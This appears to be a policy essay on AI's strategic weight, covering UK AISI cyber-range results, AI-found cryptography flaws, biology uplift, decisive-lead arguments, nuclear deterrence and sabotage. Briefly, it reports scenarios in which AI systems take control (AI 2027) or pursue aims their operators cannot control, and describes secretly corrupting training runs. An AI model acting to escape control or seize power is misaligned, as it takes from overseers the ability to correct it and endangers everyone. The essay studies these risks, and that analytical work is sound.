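The Last Ones was an easy target because it had weak defences and its designers had planted a way in. AISI then spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a harder network with no planted route, working with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

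| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides running known tools, the models formed hypotheses, tried experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

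Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the safeguards, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching. Safeguards matter for criminals who use the public version, but an intelligence agency might get a version without them. AISI can correct the setup error and run the test again.

The biggest gap between AISI's tests and a real attack is that nobody was defending the test networks. AISI noted this in April, along with the fact that models were not penalised for setting off alarms. In a real company, staff who notice an intruder can disconnect machines and reset passwords, and a median run of 15 hours gives them time to respond. But many companies have nobody watching at night, and a model can attack at any hour.

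The results are good evidence that hacking a well-built but unmonitored network has become cheap. They do not establish the offence-defence balance, because $168 is only the attacker's cost, and AISI did not measure how much more a company would have to spend to make the attack fail. Using an AI system to monitor the network all night might also be cheap.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39 per cent, up from Sol's 17 per cent, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". AISI nevertheless said that its own results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, without human help, build working exploits for many hardened real-world systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when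 given only a broad goal.

AI's cyber capabilities are changing so quickly that any single result is a poor guide to the next year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that newer models then beat the trend. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI also regards hacking skill increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Developers will therefore find it hard to improve a model's programming without also improving its ability to hack.

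### Record patching, then more attacks

Outside the tests, defenders seem to have made large gains first. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. AISI has used frontier models to look for mistakes in the settings of its own research platform. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, while observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks.

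That had changed by late November. The NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models with software that security firms had written to test their clients' defences. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC did not publish a count, and it has some reason to sound alarmed because it wants companies to patch. Still, the table on slow patching would lead us to expect this pattern. AI can help defenders most by finding new flaws for software makers to fix, but attackers can still succeed using old flaws that nobody has patched.

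A burst of patches protects those who install them at once but can leave anyone who waits a month in more danger than before. Each patch shows attackers roughly where the flaw was, and AI can shorten the time they need to work out the rest. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

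Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that attackers can also use AI more freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computers, whereas a hospital that lets an agent change settings on its own network risks shutting down a ward. The argument is strong for automatic defence in real time but weaker for finding flaws before release, when a mistake means only some wasted work for a developer.

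### One discovery that helps both sides

Some flaws are in the mathematics rather than in any one program. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption and signature methods meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of the cryptography now in use. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

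The attack is a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. Designers want an attacker's work to grow exponentially with key length, so that slightly longer keys make an attack infeasible. The work grows much more slowly in a quasi-polynomial-time attack, so lengthening keys adds less protection.

In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American lattice-based standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

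The same discovery therefore weakens one group of systems and helps defenders choose a better one. Nobody is publicly known to have a quantum computer that could run such an attack at scale, so designers have time to respond. Publication strongly affected which side gained, because if an intelligence agency had found the attack and kept it secret, other countries might have spent years installing systems that the agency expected to break.

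In October, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that a Claude model had worked out where the unexplained seed numbers behind some American cryptography standards came from. Some people had suspected that the NSA chose them to create a secret weakness. The model traced them to an ordinary random number generator, which makes that suspicion much less plausible. The result gives defenders a reason to trust the standards they already use, without helping attackers.

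In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older form of encryption and digital signature, as Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Organisations that had already moved to longer keys were little affected, and the risk falls mainly on those with old equipment.

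Replacing a cryptographic method takes much longer than patching a browser, because these methods are built into chips, bank cards and industrial machines. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, and a later upgrade won't protect those copies. This helps explain why American officials urged a faster switch after separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

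### Why biology may be slower to defend

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology found no clear effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, one group with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the other with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group.

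Only about nine people completed the set of tasks, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Given the size of its groups, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate above 20 per cent. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. The result is strong evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills novices lack, or about the models of late 2026.

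Developers have become more cautious since then. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, treats that model as reaching the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns existing weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance. These judgements do not contradict the trial, because a company can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution.

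If AI does make biological attacks easier, defence may lag behind attack for longer than it would in software. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders eventually win because a flaw they find and fix is useless to the attacker. But doctors can identify a new germ and still have no way to stop it from infecting people.

AI can speed up vaccine design, but design was already the fast part of the response to Covid-19. Moderna settled on its vaccine design in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, and then health services had to reach billions of people, some of whom refused the vaccine.

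Restrictions on AI tools can delay misuse, although perhaps not for long. In October AISI reported that developers can make an open-weight protein model safer by removing dangerous data before training, but that further training by a user may undo this protection.

Attackers face delays as well. They need materials, skilled people and a way to test what they have made, and none of these is as easy to get over the internet as a software exploit. A contagious germ may also spread back to the attacker's own country, which gives most governments a strong reason not to release one. Some defences, such as better ventilation, good masks and regular sewage testing, work against many germs at once. They are the closest biological equivalent to fixing a whole class of software flaws, but people have to build and pay for them before an attack.

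### How strategic weight could rise and then fall

The flaw-finding example can also show what a lead is worth. Suppose two rival states each depend on software with 100 flaws, and their tools find 10 per cent of flaws. Each state can use 9 flaws against the other (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If one state then gets a model that finds half, it can use 45 of its rival's flaws (100 × 0.5 × 0.9), while the rival can use only 5 of the first state's (100 × 0.1 × 0.5). The model has great strategic weight at this point because of that gap.

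A state can lose its advantage well before the danger passes. When the rival gets an equally good model, each side can use 25 flaws, so neither has a lead, but both are more exposed than they were at the start. If both go on to find 99 per cent of flaws and fix them all in time, each is left with about 1.

A shift from strong offence towards defence may leave states worse off partway through. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they must then spend heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still happen are large. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but quicker and cheaper. The model is about armies, and states hack one another all the time without going to war, so it applies only loosely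 to cyber attacks.

How long AI's strategic weight lasts depends on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find. A browser maker can send a patch to most users within days, so a secret list of browser flaws may soon lose its value. A power company, however, may keep the same controllers for twenty years. If half of its flaws stay unrepaired, the company will become easier to attack as AI improves on both sides, and a state that can replace old equipment quickly will gain more from doing so than from a slightly better model.

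## The argument that a lead in AI will become decisive

A state that finds more software flaws than its rival loses that advantage once the rival gets an equally good model. Some researchers and officials think the rival may never catch up, because one country could pull so far ahead in AI that it gains a decisive advantage. Such an advantage would let it impose its will on all rivals without suffering unacceptable harm.

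Decisiveness is a very demanding standard. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The monopoly had enormous strategic weight, but it did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union.

The argument that AI will do better has five premises:

1. AI capabilities keep rising fast.
2. AI speeds up AI research, so a lead widens.
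3. Rivals cannot copy the lead in time.
4. The leader quickly turns capability into military and economic power.
5. Rivals cannot deter or stop the leader.

Even a fast-growing lead would not be decisive if rivals could quickly copy the leader's advances, or if the leader's army and companies were slow to use them.

### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known strong version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that a vast number of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He compared the military result to the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces with far better technology than Iraq's won the ground campaign in about 100 hours. He argued that a lead of mere months might be enough even to disable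 a rival's nuclear forces.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, adds a timetable to the argument. American and Chinese developers race to automate AI research, and in one of the two endings the AI systems take control, so neither country wins. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast a "basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed.

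In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised only the possibility that a temporary lead could become durable, because AI can help make better AI.

Officials have adopted the goal of leading in AI more readily than the argument that a lead will be decisive. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain. President Trump's *AI Action Plan* (2025) sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government can pursue these goals because it expects a useful advantage, without believing that the advantage will be decisive.

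The strong version of this argument is reaching people who work on defence. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Two months later, Croxton wrote in Defense One that superintelligent AI, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might arrive as soon as 2027 (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

Three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, hold a weaker view. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that current American defence plans cannot preserve security by themselves as AI improves. But they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

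### Are capabilities still rising fast?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete in 50% of attempts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the horizon was doubling about every four to four and a half months. At that rate it grows six- to eightfold in a year.

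Broader measures have also risen quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months earlier. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally have taken about four months. This is good evidence that progress had not stalled, though one jump between two companies' models does little to show that the trend had sped up.

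Developers need more chips, electricity, water and skilled staff to keep up this pace. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect a country's AI capabilities to follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off as these inputs run short. Their model has no numbers, so planners cannot use it to work out whether capabilities will level off in 2028 or 2045. The date matters because capabilities could rise for years and still level off before reaching what a decisive advantage requires.

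The time horizon is also hard to translate into real work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their older forecasting method, which relied on the time horizon, had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a model's horizon must be before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

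OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models.

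These shares cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, probably the ones they expected an agent to manage. By September, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A day of agent work may produce much less than a day of human work, so this figure measures use better than output.

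Automating a large share of research tasks may speed up research only modestly. If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). But researchers also wait for experiments to run. If computer time took up half of each project and AI did not shorten it, research would go only 1.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.77).

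Google DeepMind's evidence seems to conflict. Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated but, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

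On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In this process, AI helps to build its successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

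Both statements can be true, since AI can do much of the work on a new model without speeding up research as a whole if the remaining problems get harder or computer time is the bottleneck. The October finding deserves more trust because it comes from a formal safety assessment, while the chief of a company with four new products has an obvious reason to describe progress as fast. Four releases in five weeks are also better evidence of Google's schedule than of how quickly its researchers make discoveries.

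The strongest evidence of acceleration concerns Anthropic. METR recently estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives from this a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which matches 80 per cent of a doubling in multiplicative terms (2 to the power of 0.8). The same calculation for METR's full range gives 1.2 to 2.4 times, so the effect could be slight or very large.

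### How a constant lead can still widen

Two developers can stay the same number of months apart while the gap between their models grows. If one follows the same path as the other six months later, the gap in capability depends on how much progress the leader makes in six months.

| Speed of the leader's research | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|
| Historical rate | 6 months of ordinary progress |
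| 1.7 times as fast | About 10 months |
| 10 times as fast | 5 years |
| 50 times as fast | 25 years |

Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year corresponds to the ten-times row. A developer six months ahead would need a speed-up closer to 50 times to reach a lead of 20 or 30 years, like the one in the Gulf War. Even then, the lead would be in years of AI progress, and the developer would still have to turn better AI into better weapons before the six months ran out.

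Whether research could speed up that much depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI researchers need six months to double their software's efficiency. If each further doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, five doublings take about 20 months, and progress keeps getting faster. If each takes 25 per cent longer because the easy ideas have been used up, five doublings take about 49 months, and progress keeps slowing. In both cases AI speeds up research compared with people working alone, so a speed-up today is not enough to tell which case applies.

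Leads among AI companies have sometimes closed quickly. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini Is Cooked But GCP Is Cooking* judged that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of reaching the top again. By 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had scored Google's new model at 53 on its index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model outside the smaller Flash line. This is evidence against the idea that leads already widen by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which one developer works ten times as fast as it used to.

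### The November forecast and its record

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

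Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
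| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that show a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods counts for less than it seems to, because they share evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on other figures from Anthropic. If METR is wrong or Anthropic's progress has been unusual, many of the dates will be wrong together. The forecasters say METR's report influenced them more than anything else.

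The forecasters also had to explain why their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large at less than 4 per cent. Either the model or METR's measurement could be wrong. Suppose an analyst fully trusted the 4 per cent, and thought METR would report a figure this high 60 per cent of the time if the speed-up were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The analyst should then put the chance that it is real at 20 per cent (0.024 ÷ 0.12). An analyst who trusted the model less should put the chance higher, and the forecasters had good reason to doubt the model. They say their analysis of what went wrong is highly preliminary.

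*AI 2027*'s predictions have been too fast in some respects and too slow in others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, so that a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. By November, however, they judged that AI was speeding up research to a degree that the scenario had placed five months later.

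This record is respectable for such a difficult subject, and the group deserves credit for publishing its errors. But a defence ministry should not plan around the latest date alone when a forecast moves by more than a year in three months.

### From a capable model to strategic weight

A capability forecast estimates what an AI system will be able to do. Strategic weight also depends on who else has such a system, what else the system needs to work, and how rivals respond. If American and Chinese developers both automated AI research in March 2027, the forecasters would have been right about the technology, but neither country would have gained a lead.

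Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos describe a way capability could bring strategic advantage, and events have since partly tested it. They consider problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a method to break a code. They estimate that a small team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars to produce one promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. If the thousand cost $300, an AI-generated idea would be as cost-effective as the team's even if it were only about one three-millionth as likely to succeed.

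Claude found the new attack on lattice cryptography a year later, but no state gained a secret lead from it. An equally capable model would have had far greater strategic weight if it had broken the main American cryptographic standards for one intelligence agency alone.

Discoveries in the physical world need more steps before they can be used. Generous and colleagues note that AI has identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. These could eventually help with armour or hypersonic missiles, but someone first has to make a promising material, test it, and manufacture it in quantity.

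### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A government that has lost the AI race may still have nuclear missiles. To impose its will on such a rival, the leader has to prevent it from retaliating or make its threat to retaliate unconvincing. Most large nuclear powers hide part of their forces on submarines or mobile land launchers, so that some would survive even a surprise attack.

AI could help the leading country find its rival's submarines. Submarines give off faint sounds and leave small disturbances in the water, and software can pick out patterns in sensor data that analysts would miss. Underwater drones could carry the sensors. But software cannot recover a signal that no sensor recorded, and seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so the leader would have to place huge numbers of sensors in waters that the rival watches.

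The leader would also need almost perfect results. If it had a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived. An American Ohio-class submarine carries up to 20 missiles. A defence system with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each missile would have only a 12 per cent chance of stopping all 20.

These calculations assume that each submarine's fate is independent of the others', which overstates the defender's security. A new sensor that worked on one submarine might work on all of them. The leader could also track submarines for months in peacetime to check that the method was reliable, though it could not rehearse destroying them all at once.

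A mobile launcher can drive away after the attacker finds it. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was found, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead wrecks launchers within 4 kilometres, covering the whole area takes about 25 warheads per launcher. Fewer would be enough if the launcher had to stay on roads, and one might be enough if drones followed it until the missile arrived. AI would therefore help most by tracking a launcher continuously.

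Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as an example of overwhelming superiority, but it also gives reason for caution. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and the US Air Force's later survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors are much better now, but the coalition controlled the sky over Iraq, and no attacker would start with that advantage over Russia or China.

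States can use AI to hide their nuclear forces as well as to find those of others. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that deception, such as decoys and false signals, could defeat AI-aided searches for these forces. A state can also prepare for the loss of its leaders or communications. British missile submarines carry handwritten instructions from the prime minister for use if the government in London has been destroyed.

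Generous and colleagues are less confident that defenders can keep up. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the successor to the Ohio class, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI found a weakness in such a system, engineers might not be able to fix it in time. The researchers therefore suggest preparing several different means of retaliation, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but they acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

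They also worry about attacks that nobody can trace, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. This problem is more immediate than transparent oceans, since hackers already disguise their origins. But an anonymous attacker has trouble coercing anyone, because it usually has to reveal itself to demand concessions.

The case that AI will soon allow a safe first strike on a large nuclear power is weak. It is stronger for a strike on a country with only a few submarines or launchers, and for a strike several decades from now. Nuclear deterrence also mainly protects a state's most vital interests. No one expects China to start a nuclear war over export markets lost to American companies, so an AI leader could still gain a great deal without being able to defeat its rivals' missiles.

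### The threat of sabotage

Rivals could also act before the leader's advantage is complete. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that the threat of sabotage already restrains the great powers. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and since every state expects this, none should try.

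Saboteurs could begin with spying and then secretly corrupt a training run, perhaps with the help of an employee. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and accept some inspection, to keep sabotage from growing into a wider war.

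Data centres are vulnerable. Clancy and Naugle list chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as targets, and point out that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. This is evidence that a state at war will attack data centres, but much weaker evidence that a state at peace would attack those in a nuclear-armed rival's territory.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not see a breakthrough coming. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm. Automated AI research would make breakthroughs even harder to detect, since a developer could improve its models quickly on chips it already owned. A rival might then strike too late, or attack a harmless project because of a false alarm.

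The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, a government retaliates after an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas the sabotage scheme requires it to strike first, based on a prediction about what a training run will produce. There is also no agreed point at which a better model counts as a bid for dominance.

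Defenders of the scheme can reply that it does not need a precise threshold. A leader who sees even a modest chance of losing a hundred-billion-dollar data centre may slow down or offer guarantees. That is plausible for a project whose owners want profits, but less so for a government that believes in a decisive advantage, because the belief that makes rivals willing to attack also makes the government willing to risk an attack.

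Sabotage usually causes delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. But a delay may be all a rival needs. A six-month delay erases a six-month lead, at least until the leader recovers its pace. Sabotage is therefore a serious obstacle to a leader with a short lead and computers in a few known places. It works less well against a leader with a long head start, hidden data centres or good defences against hackers.

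### How AI can gain weight without a decisive lead

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, describes five problems that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, could pose for national security. Only one of them requires a state to gain a decisive advantage.

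| Problem | An example | Does it require a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A first cyber strike that leaves a rival unable to respond | Yes |
| Systemic shifts in power | One country's economy outgrows another's for decades | No |
| Non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction | A small group produces a dangerous germ | No |
| Artificial entities with agency | An AI system pursues aims that its operators cannot control | No |
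| Instability | A state attacks because it fears falling behind | No, fear of one is enough |

A systemic shift can be very large without a single moment of victory. If AI helped one economy grow by 5 per cent a year while a rival of the same size grew by 2 per cent, the first would be about 79 per cent larger than the second after 20 years. The richer country could then afford more ships, more research and more help for its allies. The rival would have lost a great deal of influence even though its nuclear weapons still worked and nobody had forced it to surrender.

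Wider access to dangerous weapons could reduce the leader's relative power. If a small group could cause damage that once required a state, every government, including the one leading in AI, would have more to fear. Generous and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI did not yet let small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, but warned that this might change as the technology advances. They also considered an AI system outside human control a new kind of adversary, which might be impossible to deter because it has no cities to lose.

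Instability may be the most immediate of the five problems, because it depends on what governments believe. A government that wrongly believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could attack the rival's data centres. Forecasts of rapid progress can therefore affect security before anyone knows whether they are correct.

### What the five premises multiply to

A chain of likely premises can lead to an unlikely conclusion. Suppose an analyst gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.8, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five hold is:

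*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33*

Someone can find every step convincing and still think that the whole argument will probably fail. If each of the five premises has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them hold is 0.59. At 0.6 each, it is only 0.08. Small differences in judgement about each premise can explain why informed people disagree so widely about the conclusion.

This calculation can mislead in the other direction. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50 per cent chance and multiplied them to get about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later chances should rise. Similarly, AI that had made research 50 times as fast would probably also be good at helping an army use it.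 An analyst who forgets this will set the later probabilities too low, and dividing the argument into more steps will make the error larger.

The 0.33 also covers only one route to a decisive advantage. AI might discover a single extraordinary weapon without first speeding up AI research, or a country might build up an overwhelming lead slowly through economic growth. A rival might also fall far behind because of a political crisis at home. If these three routes each had an independent 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of the four succeeded would be 51 per cent (1 − 0.67 × 0.9³).

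But the routes are not fully independent, because most of them require overcoming nuclear deterrence. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that anyone finds a way to do that, the combined chance of success for those routes cannot exceed 20 per cent. Evidence about submarines and mobile launchers could therefore change the estimate more than another year of rising benchmark scores.

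## The argument that slow adoption will limit AI's weight

A state that leads in AI still has to turn better models into more production and stronger armed forces. Many scholars who study past technologies expect this to be slow. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which adds to a country's power only as firms and armies reorganize their work around it, a process that has usually taken decades. If AI follows the same pattern, its strategic weight will grow gradually, and states that adopt it well will gain more than states that invent it first.

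Adoption could matter more than invention. Suppose a new kind of AI raises output by 20 per cent in every workplace that reorganises around it. One country invents it and reorganises 2 per cent of its economy each year. A second country gets the technology three years later but reorganises 4 per cent a year. The second country catches up in year six, when both have reorganised 12 per cent of their economies. By year ten, the second country's output has risen by 5.6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the first.

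The result depends on adoption being slow. If both countries could reorganise 30 per cent of their economies a year, the inventor would be 90 per cent finished before the second country started, and a three-year lead would be worth a great deal.

### Engineers and inventors

Jeffrey Ding, who helped develop the formula for strategic level, makes the fullest case that adoption matters in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), and explains it in The New Bazaar's interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). Ding links each of the three industrial revolutions to a general-purpose technology: the steam engine, electricity and the computer. He argues that the country that came out ahead each time was the one that spread the technology most widely through its economy.

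France produced many of the major breakthroughs of the first industrial revolution, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics. Between 1870 and 1913, the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates. Ding argues that the United States still pulled ahead because it trained a wider base of mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century, Japan led the world in consumer electronics, and its productivity rose from about 30 per cent of the American level to within 5 per cent of it. But Japan lagged in bringing computers into other industries, especially services, and never overtook the United States.

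Ding concludes that when the aim is widespread adoption, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". Engineering courses turn early users' discoveries into standard methods that less gifted people can follow. He therefore pays more attention to how many people a country trains to apply AI than to which country has the best laboratory. He thinks the United States has an advantage because its universities set their own courses, whereas China has tried to introduce an AI degree across its whole university system.

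Ding's argument rests on only three cases, and he knew how each one ended. Britain also had cheap coal, the United States had an enormous home market, and Japan's share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Any of these could explain part of the result. The cases are good evidence that the inventor of a technology does not automatically gain the most from it, but they provide little evidence about how long the next technology will take to spread.

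### How armed forces adopted electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the same reasoning to war. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns. It also made factories more productive. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing, and by 1919 they supplied 55 per cent. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end.

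Military adoption was slow even in the leading countries. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet could fire all of a ship's main guns together from one central position. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

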